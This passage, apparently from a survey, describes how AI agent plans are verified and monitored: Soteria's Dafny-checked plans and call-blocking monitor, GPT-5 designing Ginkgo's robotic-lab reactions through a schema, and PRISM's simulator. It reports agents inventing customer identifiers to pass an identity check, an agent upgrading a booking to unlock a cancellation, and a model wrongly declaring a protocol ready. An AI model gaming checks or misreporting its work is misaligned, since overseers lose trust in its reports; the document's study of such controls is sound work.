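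The third check is whether the plan follows the policy rules. The verifier logs the calls on each path through the plan, with their order, inputs and results. All the rules must hold for that log at every state where the plan can end. The path to NOT_PERMITTED satisfies the rule about flown flights because its log contains no cancellation. The log for the path to DONE contains a cancellation but no call to NoFlown, so Dafny reports an error and Soteria rejects the plan.

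The language model then receives a message identifying the failed rule and writes a new version of the plan. The rule requires a call to NoFlown that returns "true", so the new plan has to make the call and stop if somebody has already flown. The model gets up to eight retries in the main experiments. If no version passes every check, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan and warns the agent about the rules that remain unproved.

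Long plans are harder to get right, so Soteria has a library of sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling and refunding. Each has its own contract, and the main plan calls it as if it were a tool. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed verification when the model could use sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write everything out. Plans can't loop back to an earlier state, which limits what they can express but keeps the number of paths finite.

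### Agents that depart from their plans

Verifying a plan provides little information about a run if the agent departs from the plan. Agents often did so in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, where the models had their plan in the prompt but nothing forced them to follow it. The study's summary reports that 22–45% of runs followed the plan, but the share was only 12% for Gemma 4 26B on coding tasks.

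Agents followed longer plans less often. In a simulated household, they kept to plans of four or five steps in about 37–50% of runs, but to plans of six or seven steps in only 5–21%. These figures are rough because the program that matched actions to planned steps agreed only weakly with human annotators, who agreed just as weakly with each other.

Plan quality, as rated by another language model, was also a poor predictor of whether a run would succeed. Its correlation with success was never above 0.19 in the household tasks, and a good plan can't help much if the agent ignores it.

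Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined the same problem in 21,120 runs of a coding agent. The standard instructions told the agent to find the faulty code, write a test that reproduces the fault, repair the code and then validate the repair. Their measure of order compares when each phase first occurred. One run scored 3/4 because the agent wrote its test before looking through the code, which left only three of the four phases in the right relative order.

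How closely agents followed the plan depended on the model. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the test that reproduces the fault, while Devstral-small kept to the order but added its own steps. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced departures from it and raised the success rate. But agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan, which is a good reason to check a plan before reminding an agent of it.

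### How the monitor and the plan work together

Soteria's monitor logs the calls the agent has made. Before each new call, it tests the tool's precondition, adds the proposed call to a copy of the log, and tests the policy rules. If a rule would fail, it blocks the call.

In He and colleagues' example, the agent looks up RES123 and immediately tries to cancel it. The log contains no call to NoFlown, so the monitor blocks the cancellation and reports the missing call to the agent. The agent calls NoFlown, which returns "true", and retries the cancellation, which the monitor now allows. The monitor tests real values instead of conditions that cover every possibility, so Dafny isn't involved at this stage. The tests take very little time compared with the language model's work.

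The monitor also compares each result with the tool's postcondition. If they don't match, Soteria ends the run, since a plan verified with a wrong contract can't be trusted.

Blocking an action doesn't tell the agent how to finish the task. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied agents on an earlier version of the airline and retail tests, with a language model that reviewed each action and could reject it. The reviewer intercepted actions in up to 94% of runs, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. After a rejection, they completed the task in at most 21% of runs, and almost never in the harder retail tasks. In many of the violations, agents invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check.

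The paper's abstract gives the 94% as a share of unsafe actions rather than of runs. Dantas and colleagues repeat this stronger claim in their survey but note that it comes from a single study. Both models in the study were small, which probably explains part of the low success rate. Blocking was also incomplete, because after three rejected attempts the program carried out the last one anyway.

Soteria gives a blocked agent the verified plan to follow instead, as a flowchart. Branches disappear as results rule them out, such as the branch that leads to cancellation if the booking turns out to be 26 hours old. This resembles the reminders that helped Liu and colleagues' coding agents, but the flowchart shows only the steps that are still relevant.

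The agent may still depart from the flowchart as long as it doesn't break any rules. For example, if the customer also asks about reservation RES456, the agent can look it up even though the plan doesn't mention it. For tasks where any departure is unacceptable, a strict mode would block that lookup.

Unlike a monitor that only blocks calls, a plan can also ensure that the agent takes a required later step, such as reading a file back after writing it.

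### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and computing jobs. In the airline and retail tasks, a language model plays the customer. They compared Soteria with an agent that had only the policy in its prompt, and with three other ways of guarding an agent: NeMo Guardrails, in which a language model judges each call, and AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, which check calls against written rules.

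A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. Each cell shows the success rate of the best alternative, followed by Soteria's.

| | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50% → 60% | 20% → 35% | 2% → 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% → 62% | 39% → 46% | 2% → 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% → 70% | 32% → 56% | 5% → 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% → 88% | 46% → 90% | 12% → 19% |

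Soteria came first in every comparison and recorded no violations. For Opus 4.6 on airline tasks, the success rate rose from 56% to 88%, or from 28 to 44 successes out of 50, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance.

Much of Opus 4.6's gain in retail came from making database changes that it otherwise left undone. In one task, a customer wanted to exchange an item. Without Soteria, the agent identified the customer, the order and the product in 11 calls, several of them repeats, and then handed the case to a human. Across the retail tasks that required a database change, it made the expected change in 57%. With Soteria, it did so every time, because the plan specified which change to make and when.

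The smaller gains are less certain. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three retries per plan instead of eight. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping 95% intervals. Soteria still had no violations in any run, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run.

Soteria also costs more in conversations, because it makes a new plan each time the customer replies. With Opus 4.6, an airline task cost \$0.80 under Soteria and \$0.34 under AgentSpec. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, Soteria cost less than half as much as the unguarded agent.

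### What each part contributes

To separate the effects of the parts, He and colleagues added them one at a time on the airline tasks. Each cell in this table gives the percentage of tasks completed, followed by the percentage completed without a violation.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked plan | 54% → 44% | 13 | 58% → 32% | 27 |
| Verification added | 56% → 46% | 10 | 56% → 32% | 24 |
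| Sub-plans added | 54% → 50% | 12 | 62% → 38% | 22 |
| Monitor added | 60% → 60% | 0 | 62% → 62% | 0 |

Verification alone raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 44% to 46%, or one task out of 50, and didn't change Gemini's. Ten violations remained for GPT-5.4-mini and 24 for Gemini, because some plans had not passed in full and the agents could depart from those that had. Adding the monitor removed all the remaining violations. Gemini's completion rate stayed at 62%, so its success rate rose only because it now followed the rules in the tasks it completed.

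The experiment doesn't test the monitor with an unverified plan, so the results can't show how much verification adds once a monitor is in place. Verification might matter little for rules that the monitor can enforce by blocking a call, but it should matter more where the agent can't recover from an earlier mistake, since a monitor detects such a mistake only when a later call becomes impossible.

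### What the zero-violation score covers

The monitor and the scoring use the same rules. The monitor blocks any call that would break one of them, so the score of zero shows mainly that the monitor works as intended. The score would still be zero if a rule were missing or wrong.

While auditing the results, He and colleagues corrected rules that misstated the policy and added missing ones. The final rules therefore fit these 207 tasks partly because the tasks had exposed the errors. New tasks would be a fairer test of how complete the rules are.

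The published list of rules still has gaps. The airline's policy sets compensation at \$100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and \$50 for a delayed one. The printed formula accepts either amount, and no other formula ties the amount to whether the flight was cancelled or delayed. An agent could therefore give three passengers \$300 for a delay, twice what the policy allows, and no violation would be recorded.

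Another case shows how hard it can be to decide what a policy means. An unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it without checking for flown flights. He and colleagues regard the upgrade as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, but the benchmark gave the run full credit. Soteria's own rules, as printed in the paper, would allow an agent to upgrade the reservation, look it up again, check for flown flights and then cancel it.

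The airline benchmark has had other problems of this kind. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists faults in 24 of the 50 tasks in the original version, including wrong answers and contradictory policies. Soteria's tests used the second version. Anthropic left that version's airline results out of its report on Opus 4.6 because of loopholes in the policy. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since corrected many of the tasks for a third version. Barres, the lead author of the second version, dates the third to March 2026.

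The models also ran at a low reasoning setting if they had one. Anthropic offers four effort levels for Opus 4.6, and the default is the second highest. In Anthropic's own tests, the model completed 91.9% of the retail tasks at the highest level without Soteria. In He and colleagues' tests at low effort, it completed 53.5% without Soteria and 90.4% with it. Anthropic's figure counts completed runs even if they broke a rule, and the test conditions may have differed in other ways. But a verified plan may have made up for reasoning the model could have done at a higher setting. Newer models may need less help, since Opus 4.6 now ranks joint 42nd of 248 in Epoch AI's comparison of models across benchmarks.

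On Toolathlon, the result depends on how much the rules matter. Counting every completed task, whether or not the agent broke a rule, gives a different picture:

| Toolathlon tasks completed, out of 43 | Unguarded | Soteria |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 |

Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 completed fewer tasks with Soteria. Many of the violations in the unguarded runs were failures to take a precaution, such as listing a folder before writing a file to it. The score does not distinguish failures that did harm from those that didn't. Skipping the listing did no harm if the folder was empty, and the user would then have been better off with the unguarded agent, but the precaution was worth a few unfinished tasks if the file would otherwise have replaced somebody's work.

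Contracts can also misdescribe tools. The monitor detects a wrong contract only if a result contradicts it, and it can't detect an effect that the contract leaves out. Suppose that cancelling one booking also cancelled a companion's linked booking, but the contract listed only the first cancellation. The tool's result would match the contract, so the monitor wouldn't detect that the companion had lost a seat. A missing fridge door caused the same kind of false pass.

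### The work of writing the rules

Soteria uses a language model to draft the contracts and policy rules, and people then correct them. He et al. checked each policy clause by clause for rules about database changes that no formula covered yet. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon.

That is little work for a company that handles the same requests every day. Four hours spread over 10,000 conversations would be about 1.4 seconds each. But the company has to review the rules again whenever it adds a tool or changes a policy.

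The effort also stays small partly because the rules cover only what the log of tool calls records. Sah and colleagues, who worked with the same family of tests, counted an irreversible change as a violation if the agent hadn't first summarised it and got the customer's explicit consent. None of Soteria's airline or retail formulas includes this requirement. Customers give consent in the conversation, and no tool call records it. An agent could make all the required checks and cancel the right reservation without breaking any of these formulas, even if the customer had only asked what cancelling would cost.

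## GPT-5's experiment designs for Ginkgo's robotic laboratory

In Soteria, the language model writes the whole plan. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that builds and runs robotic laboratories, had GPT-5 only fill in a form listing what should go into each reaction. Ginkgo's staff decided in advance how the robots would carry out the reactions.

The reactions make proteins without living cells. Technicians break open bacteria and collect the fluid from inside them, called lysate, which contains the machinery that builds proteins. When mixed with DNA, salts, sugars and other ingredients, the lysate makes whatever protein the DNA encodes. The test protein glows green, so the brightness of a mixture shows how much of the protein it contains.

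GPT-5's task was to find mixtures that made the protein more cheaply. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that GPT-5's cheapest mixture cost \$422 per gram of protein, compared with \$698 for the previous record. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) explains that the company checked every design beforehand to prevent "paper experiments", which look plausible in text but which robots can't carry out.

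### A form with rules at three levels

The robots use plastic plates with 384 small wells, in 16 rows and 24 columns. Each well holds a reaction of 20 microlitres (µL), less than half a drop of water.

The check uses a *schema*, a typed form with rules. It sets out which entries a design must contain, what kind of value each entry takes and what limits the values must meet. Ginkgo's staff wrote the schema with Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, and gave it three levels:

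- The plate level covers the layout, including which columns to reserve and how many control wells there are and where they go.
- The sample level covers a single mixture and checks that it appears in the required number of wells.
- The reagent list gives the volume of each ingredient in a mixture. The schema checks that the laboratory stocks the ingredient and that the volume is allowed.

A full plate tests 78 mixtures in four wells each, which takes 312 wells. The first three columns (48 wells) are for known amounts of the purified protein, which the laboratory needs to convert brightness into grams. The remaining 24 wells are for controls.

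Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the programs that move the plates, dispense the liquids and run the instruments, and other software turned each accepted form into a run of these programs. GPT-5 couldn't put steps in the wrong order or forget the incubation, because the form doesn't list any steps. Since the sequence of actions hardly varied, the check mostly had to establish whether the numbers fitted, and didn't have to track states as VAL does.

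GPT-5 still made mistakes on the form. For each round of experiments, the team had it generate twice as many designs as they needed, because some would fail the check.

### A design that passes and one that fails

The robots add 9 µL to every well whatever the design: 2 µL of a base buffer, 2 µL of DNA solution and 5 µL of lysate. GPT-5 could choose what went into the other 11 µL, or 11,000 nanolitres (nL).

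Design A below uses the volumes from a sample form in Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo and OpenAI Cell Free Protein Synthesis (CFPS) automation interface*, the project's published code, but groups the 17 ingredients. Design B is an invented variant with more sugar.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Plate: rows × columns | 16 × 24 | 16 × 24 |
| Plate: columns for purified protein | 3 | 3 |
| Sample: wells per mixture | 4 | 4 |
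| Reagents: salts | 3,150 nL | 3,150 nL |
| Reagents: extra buffer | 750 nL | 750 nL |
| Reagents: amino acids | 2,000 nL | 2,000 nL |
| Reagents: sugars | 1,350 nL | 2,350 nL |
| Reagents: phosphate | 600 nL | 600 nL |
| Reagents: building blocks for RNA | 1,650 nL | 1,650 nL |
| Reagents: other additives | 900 nL | 900 nL |
| Reagents: water | 600 nL | 600 nL |
| Total | 11,000 nL | 12,000 nL |

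Design A fills the well exactly. Design B would bring it to 21 µL, so a rule on the total rejects it.

GPT-5 could fix design B by removing another ingredient. It could also enter −400 nL of water, which would bring the total back to 11,000 nL but is physically impossible. The schema therefore needs a second rule that no volume can be negative.

A good schema check also reports why it rejected an entry. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) describes a similar check on commands to laboratory instruments. A command that fails the check is not sent to the instrument, and the model gets a message identifying the entry and the limit it broke, much as VAL identifies the unmet precondition.

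### The two flawed plates

Over six rounds, the laboratory ran 480 plates that GPT-5 had designed, with 29,527 different mixtures. Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in two of the plates, or 0.4%.

In the first, GPT-5 overrode the fixed volume of base buffer to make room for other ingredients. The design kept to the 20 µL limit on paper, but the wells ended up with more. The likely reason is that a dispenser puts 2 µL of buffer into every well at the start, whatever the form says. Suppose that a design lists 1 µL of buffer and 12 µL of chosen ingredients. With the DNA and lysate, the form and the well then have different totals:

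$$\text{form: } 1 + 12 + 2 + 5 = 20 \qquad\qquad \text{well: } 2 + 12 + 2 + 5 = 21$$

Most ingredients would be about 5% more dilute than the design stated, and the base buffer would be almost twice as concentrated. The schema had let GPT-5 choose a quantity that was fixed. The team changed the schema to reject such designs.

In Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, gives a slightly different account. When GPT-5 gained access to new ingredients, it tried to fit in as many as possible and set the water to a negative volume. Ginkgo's technicians saw the problem and ran the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger volume than planned. This is probably the same plate. If so, the fault passed the schema check, but the technicians caught it and decided it wasn't worth stopping for.

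The second flaw came from a program that GPT-5 wrote while preparing a later design. The program converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand, so 400 nL became 0.0004 µL instead of 0.4 µL. In the resulting design, each well contained only glucose and ribose, presumably along with the buffer, DNA and lysate that the robots add to every well. Perhaps the other volumes were rounded to zero, though this wouldn't explain why the two sugars remained.

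The robots carried out this design without difficulty, but the wells produced no protein. The machinery in the lysate has to copy the DNA into RNA before it can make protein, and the wells had no added building blocks for RNA. The schema did not represent the goal, so it allowed a plan that was executable but not valid. A physical simulation of the robots, the method *PRISM* (2026) describes, would probably have passed the plan too, since every movement was possible.

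A rule that every test mixture must contain at least one building block for RNA would have stopped the sugar plate and accepted all six of the best mixtures that Smith and colleagues list. A stricter rule requiring GMP, one of the usual building blocks, would have rejected the \$422 mixture, which uses the simpler compound guanine instead.

Two is also a minimum. People notice a plate that makes no protein, but if a bug had halved the amount of one additive, the plate would probably have looked like a set of mediocre mixtures, and nobody would have had a reason to look for a bug. The results would still have been correct for the mixtures in the wells, but they wouldn't have tested the idea in GPT-5's notes.

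Other faults were in the liquids, which the form described only by name, concentration and volume. In the first round, GPT-5 noted that wells with the same mixture gave very different results, with a standard deviation of more than 40% of the mean on some plates. Some ingredients had come out of solution, and the dispenser handled others inaccurately. Ginkgo's staff diluted several stock solutions and changed others, after which the median plate had a standard deviation of 17% of the mean. The designs for the earlier plates had all passed the schema, and the robots' failure to deliver the specified mixtures was found only by repeating mixtures across wells and reading the results.

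### Scores from a second model

The schema determined only whether a design could run. To choose which of the passing designs were worth running, the team at first had another language model act as a senior scientist and criticise and score each design and its justification. They later dropped these scores, and in the last round graded GPT-5's reasoning against criteria written by human experts.

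| Round | Plates | How the team chose designs | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | Second model's critique | None |
| 1 | 32 | Second model's critique | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | Second model's critique | More ingredients |
| 3 | 48 | At random | Internet, a computer, the previous record's paper, better DNA and lysate |
| 4 | 62 | At random | None |
| 5 | 128 | Experts' criteria | None |

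The lowest cost per gram fell in every round, including rounds without critique scores. The best mixtures came from some designs with high scores and some with low scores. Smith and colleagues therefore could not establish that a high score meant a better design.

Round 3 brought so many improvements at once that it could have succeeded even if the selection of designs had become worse. If the team left low-scoring designs out of the early rounds, nobody knows how those would have done. A fair test would run high-scoring and low-scoring designs in the same round, with the same materials. The second model's task was also harder than judging Blocksworld plans, because there are no written rules for predicting how much protein a new mixture will make.

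### What a narrow form gains and costs

Smith and colleagues restricted GPT-5 so that it would work on mixtures rather than on writing and debugging robot programs. The restriction also made the check much easier to write, because a checker for robot programs would have needed rules for arms, lids, timers and the order of steps. With the form, a few limits on numbers covered most of the possible physical failures, and neither of the known mistakes wasted more than a plate.

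The study can't show how much the schema contributed to the low error rate, because GPT-5 never worked without it. The benefit may be smaller for newer models. *NIMO Controller* (2026) tested language models on ten typical laboratory workflows, with and without a Pydantic form. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna got all ten right either way, while smaller models running on a local computer generally did better with the form. Ten tasks are too few to reveal rare mistakes. If a model made a serious error in one of every 240 designs, the rate of known flaws in Ginkgo's plates, ten tasks would have only about a 4% chance of including such an error.

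The restriction also prevented GPT-5 from making some of the most important choices. By Smith and colleagues' figures, the previous record mixture cost \$1,676 per litre and yielded 2.39 grams of protein. The new one yielded 3.04 grams at \$422 per gram, or about \$1,283 per litre. Only about \$64 of the \$393 saved per litre came from cheaper reagents. The rest, more than 80%, came from using less lysate and DNA, and the standard procedure fixed both amounts. GPT-5 still had to find ingredients that gave a high yield with less lysate and DNA, but Ginkgo's staff had also improved both by then. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, said in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) that people set the objective and the limits and GPT-5 worked out the details.

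GPT-5 could get around the form only in its laboratory notes, where it repeatedly proposed ingredients that weren't on the list. The team asked it to rank its proposals, bought those they could find and added them to the form. Several ended up in the best mixtures, including potassium phosphate and the cheaper building blocks for RNA. Most of the enzymes it suggested weren't for sale. A narrow form works better when the model can also suggest additions, because otherwise the people who maintain the form don't learn what is missing from it.

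Another approach is to find the limits by experiment. *SPACESHIP* describes a robotic laboratory for making gold nanoparticles that separates the combinations its hardware can carry out from the smaller set in which the synthesis succeeds. The sugar plate would belong to the first set but not the second. The system estimates the boundary of the smaller set from earlier results, rather than relying on people to set it, and next tests the conditions where its estimate is least certain. This makes sense where a failed attempt wastes a few microlitres of liquid, but much less sense where it could break an instrument.

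### The designs that never ran

Smith and colleagues cite the two flaws in 480 plates as evidence that the system worked remarkably well. This figure counts false passes but not false alarms, because the laboratory didn't run the designs that the schema rejected.

Suppose GPT-5 wrote 960 designs, the schema rejected 300, and the laboratory ran 480 of the remaining 660. The laboratory would have found the same two flaws in those 480 plates whether 10 or 200 of the rejected designs would have worked. But if nearly all the accepted designs were good, the schema would have rejected about 1.5% of the good designs in the first case and 23% in the second.

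Some rejected designs probably would have worked. If Jiao's account is right, technicians ran a plate with overfull wells, so a design that breaks a volume rule can still be useful. The team could accept losing such designs because GPT-5 could quickly write more. The loss would matter more if the rejected designs had something in common, such as an unusually large dose of one ingredient, because the laboratory would then never test that kind of mixture.

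A restriction can also prevent good designs from being entered, and those designs never appear among the failures. The previous record mixture was 30% lysate, or 6 µL in a 20 µL well, but the standard procedure always adds 5 µL, so GPT-5 couldn't have entered that recipe exactly.

The team could have estimated the false alarms by asking experts to review a random sample of the rejected designs and running those that looked safe. They could also have entered designs known to be good and checked that the schema accepted them. *RoboFACTS* (2026), a study of experiments with robots, shows why such tests are worth doing. The researchers wrote a correct design for each of ten requests before asking language models for theirs. For four of the requests, all about the same experiment, the models' designs passed the general checks, but none ran because that experiment's own check was defective and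 rejected them. The researchers later repaired the check.

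## PRISM: laboratory protocols run in simulation first

PRISM, a system from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, has language models write the whole protocol, including every movement of a plate between machines, whereas at Ginkgo people wrote the robots' programs and GPT-5 only filled in a form. PRISM's models can therefore put steps in the wrong order, which a schema that checks volumes can't detect. PRISM first simulates each protocol on a digital twin and sends only those that pass to the real machines.

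In *PRISM*, Hsu, Setty and colleagues mainly tested the system on the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a routine method that copies a stretch of DNA by repeatedly heating and cooling it. A pipetting robot mixes the ingredients in a plastic plate, a sealer covers the plate with film, and a thermocycler heats and cools it. A peeler then removes the film, and a plate reader measures how brightly a dye glows, which shows whether the DNA has multiplied. A robotic arm carries the plate from machine to machine.

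### From "seal the plate" to robot commands

In PRISM, language models first turn the aim of an experiment into numbered instructions in English. A model then translates these into a list of commands, each naming a machine, an action and the details the action needs.

"Seal the plate" is a single instruction, but the sealer can't fetch the plate. The pipetting robot also holds plates in a different orientation from the sealer, and the arm can't turn a plate during a move. It has to put the plate down on an exchange station and pick it up again the other way round. The instruction therefore becomes three commands:

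1. The arm moves the plate from the pipetting robot to the exchange station.
2. The arm picks the plate up in the other orientation and puts it in the sealer.
3. The sealer seals the plate.

The thermocycler needs the first orientation again, so the plate goes back through the exchange station. The thermocycler's lid must be open before the plate arrives and closed before heating starts. The complete protocol has 18 commands.

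The models received all these rules in their prompt, but a worked example in the same prompt broke one of them by moving a plate straight from the pipetting robot to the sealer.

### Two automatic checks before the real run

MADSci, the program that controls Argonne's laboratory machines, first checks that the file has all the required entries, that each machine exists in the laboratory and can perform the requested action, and that the details have the right form. This check takes little computation but doesn't track where the plate is or whether a lid is open.

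The second check is the physical simulation. The team started from the manufacturers' computer drawings of the machines, gave each one solid surfaces and movable joints, and arranged them to match the real room, as the journal version of *PRISM* illustrates. The simulation stops with an error in any of these cases:

- Two objects collide that shouldn't touch. The gripper's contact with a plate it is picking up doesn't count, because otherwise every protocol would fail.
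- The arm reaches for a plate that isn't there.
- The arm tries to put down a plate when its gripper is empty.
- A position is out of reach, or a joint can't make the movement.

The two checks detect different faults, and some faults get past both:

| Fault | Format and capability check | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Command for a machine the laboratory doesn't have | Rejects | Not reached |
| Plate moved into a closed thermocycler | Accepts | Rejects |
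| Arm sent to the wrong place for a plate | Accepts | Rejects |
| Plate read with the film still on | Accepts | Accepts |
| DNA added to a well that should have none | Accepts | Accepts |

MADSci controls the simulated machines as well as the real ones. Only the small modules that connect it to each machine differ, sending commands to the simulation instead of the hardware. A simulated run therefore also tests how MADSci interprets the protocol file, orders the commands and handles errors. If the simulator used a separate program to read protocols, a protocol could pass in simulation but run differently on the hardware because the real controller interpreted it differently.

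The real machines can still differ from their models. The arm moves only between preset positions, so the team didn't try to match positions exactly. If somebody knocked the real sealer a few millimetres out of place, the protocol would probably still pass in simulation.

The starting state can differ too. Suppose someone has left a plate on the real exchange station while the simulated one is empty. The protocol would pass in simulation, and the real arm would then push a second plate into the first. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes VERID, which copies the recorded state of the live equipment before every virtual run. VERID tracks discrete states, much as VAL does. It runs faster than real time, whereas PRISM's simulated robots move at the speed of the real ones.

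Building a digital twin takes work. *MATTERIX* (2026), which presents a simulator for robotic chemistry, describes such twins as underexplored in automated laboratories. In *Self-Building Labs* (2026), an agent builds the twin by comparing its models with reference images and adjusting their shapes and positions. The system also screens every command during the real run.

PRISM can simulate a whole protocol because every step is written before the run. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) calls this "compiled" automation. In "interpreted" automation, a language model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, for example adding a liquid drop by drop until a solution turns purple. Nobody can check such a run in full beforehand, but the model can respond to surprises. If a pump clogs during a compiled protocol, a person usually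 has to step in.

### How six models corrected their protocols

Claude Sonnet 4.5's first PCR protocol placed the command to open the thermocycler after the command to put the plate inside. The simulation stopped at the sixth command, and the model received the details of that command, the message "Collision between microplate and bio_biometra3_96", and an instruction to rewrite the file with the correction. The system's name for the thermocycler is bio_biometra3_96. The message identifies the objects that collided but doesn't mention the lid, so the model had to work out the cause.

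Hsu and colleagues compared six models from 2025. They scored each model's first protocol against the correct list of commands, then counted how many simulated runs, including the first, it took for a protocol to pass.

| Model | Score of first protocol (F1) | Simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.94 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.88 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.88 | 3 |
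| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.88 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.82 | 3 |

Every model except GPT-5 sent the plate into a closed thermocycler and later into a closed plate reader. Opus 4.1 left out both commands to open them, and the other four put those commands too late. Opus 4.1 had 16 of the 18 commands right and added none, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 16}{2 \times 16 + 0 + 2} \approx 0.94.$$

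On real hardware, the protocol would have failed at the thermocycler and might have damaged it, despite the near-perfect F1 score. F1 measures how similar two lists are, so it can be high even when a single missing command makes the protocol impossible to carry out.

After one error message about the thermocycler, Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed that mistake and the same mistake at the plate reader. Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed only the thermocycler mistake and needed another round to fix the plate reader. Flash-Lite misread the first error message and introduced new mistakes before it found a protocol that passed. Because there was only one PCR task, a difference of one round is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

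VAL could have found the lid faults without a physical simulation of the machines. The prompt already stated that each machine must be open before a plate goes in, and a person could write that rule as a PDDL precondition for VAL to check. A physical simulation is more useful for collisions that no written rule covers.

The researchers also compared five of the models on the earlier stage, writing the English instructions. The reference answer was a protocol that GPT-5 had written and a biologist had approved. GPT-5's perfect score in the set-up that produced this protocol is therefore no evidence of its ability. Using it as the reference probably favoured GPT-5 in the other set-ups too, because a different but workable protocol could lose marks. The criteria also required an exact sentence format, which is partly why most of the other models never met all the criteria within three rounds.

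In this stage, the researchers tried splitting the work between several copies of a model, which searched for information, planned, criticised and corrected. They conclude that this was more accurate than using one copy, but their scores for PCR don't support that. For the four models other than GPT-5, splitting the work gave a higher score in two of eight comparisons and a lower one in five. Splitting the work may help more with longer protocols, where they report that single models often left out reagents, but they give no scores for those.

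### The test without a simulator

Hsu and colleagues turned the simulation off and gave Sonnet 4.5 a harder task to see whether a model could find such faults by rereading its own work. Sonnet's plan sent two plates through PCR one after the other and left both in the plate reader, which holds only one.

When asked to look for mistakes, Sonnet identified the conflict and moved the first plate to the exchange station, which blocked the second plate's route. In a second review, it found this problem and moved the first plate back to the pipetting robot. It then declared the protocol ready, although the arm would still have pushed plates into closed machines and some plates were in the wrong orientation.

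The test shows that Sonnet's approval was unreliable, but it involved only one model and one task. The researchers didn't report how many rounds Sonnet would have needed on the same task with the simulator. The request to look for mistakes was also vague. A step-by-step critique prompt like Bohnet and colleagues' might have helped Sonnet notice the closed lids, since Sonnet had the rules about them.

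### Liquids, chemistry and biology

Flash-Lite's third protocol passed the simulation even though it never removed the film from the plate. The simulated arm could carry a sealed plate into the reader without hitting anything, but the reader needs an unsealed plate to give correct results. A researcher spotted the omission and wrote an error message by hand, and the model's fourth version included the missing command. The English instructions had included the peeling step, so the model had dropped it when translating them into commands. Comparing the commands with the instructions would have revealed the omission.

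PRISM's simulator has no liquids, chemical reactions or living cells. In Sonnet's version of the protocol, the pipetting robot makes 20 transfers into four wells. Two of the wells get DNA, and the other two get water as controls, to show what the reader measures when there is no DNA to copy. If the model had put DNA in all four, the experiment would have had no control, but the protocol would still have passed because the robot could still have made the movements.

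For this reason, a researcher checks the steps, order and quantities of every protocol that passes the simulation. The review comes afterwards partly because the model rewrites the whole file in each round, so fixing a collision can also change something that was right.

The team ran one PCR protocol on the real machines, and nobody had to intervene. The wells with DNA glowed strongly, the control wells didn't, and the brightness was consistent with that of a reaction prepared by hand. This shows that a protocol generated by a language model and run in the simulator can then produce a correct result in the lab, but not how often that happens. Even if half the protocols that passed the simulation failed in reality, a single run would have had an even chance of working.

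The second protocol, Cell Painting, uses several dyes to make the parts of a cell visible under a microscope. It was never run physically because the laboratory had neither a suitable microscope nor an automatic plate washer, so a biologist reviewed it instead. All six models passed the simulation at the first attempt because the task needs little coordination between machines. Its difficulty lies mostly in the order and amounts of the liquids, so it barely tested the simulator.

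Cell Painting showed how models handle gaps in their instructions. One step was to seal a plate and keep it at 4 °C indefinitely, but the incubator's description didn't mention storage without a time limit. Five models sealed the plate and left a note asking the researcher to arrange storage. GPT-5 put it in the incubator for 24 hours and left a note that the time might need changing. Either choice could ruin the samples if nobody read the note.

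### LabCompiler: repairing the written protocol first

Robots can carry out a faulty experiment without any collision, so PRISM's simulator will accept a protocol that gives 4 °C where the reaction needs 37 °C. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks for such faults before it writes any code.

A language model searches the protocol for faults and proposes the smallest change that would fix them. The system then checks that the change fixes the faults and alters nothing else. If the check fails, the model tries again, up to 12 times. When the protocol gives no basis for a correction, the model is supposed to leave the question for a person instead of guessing.

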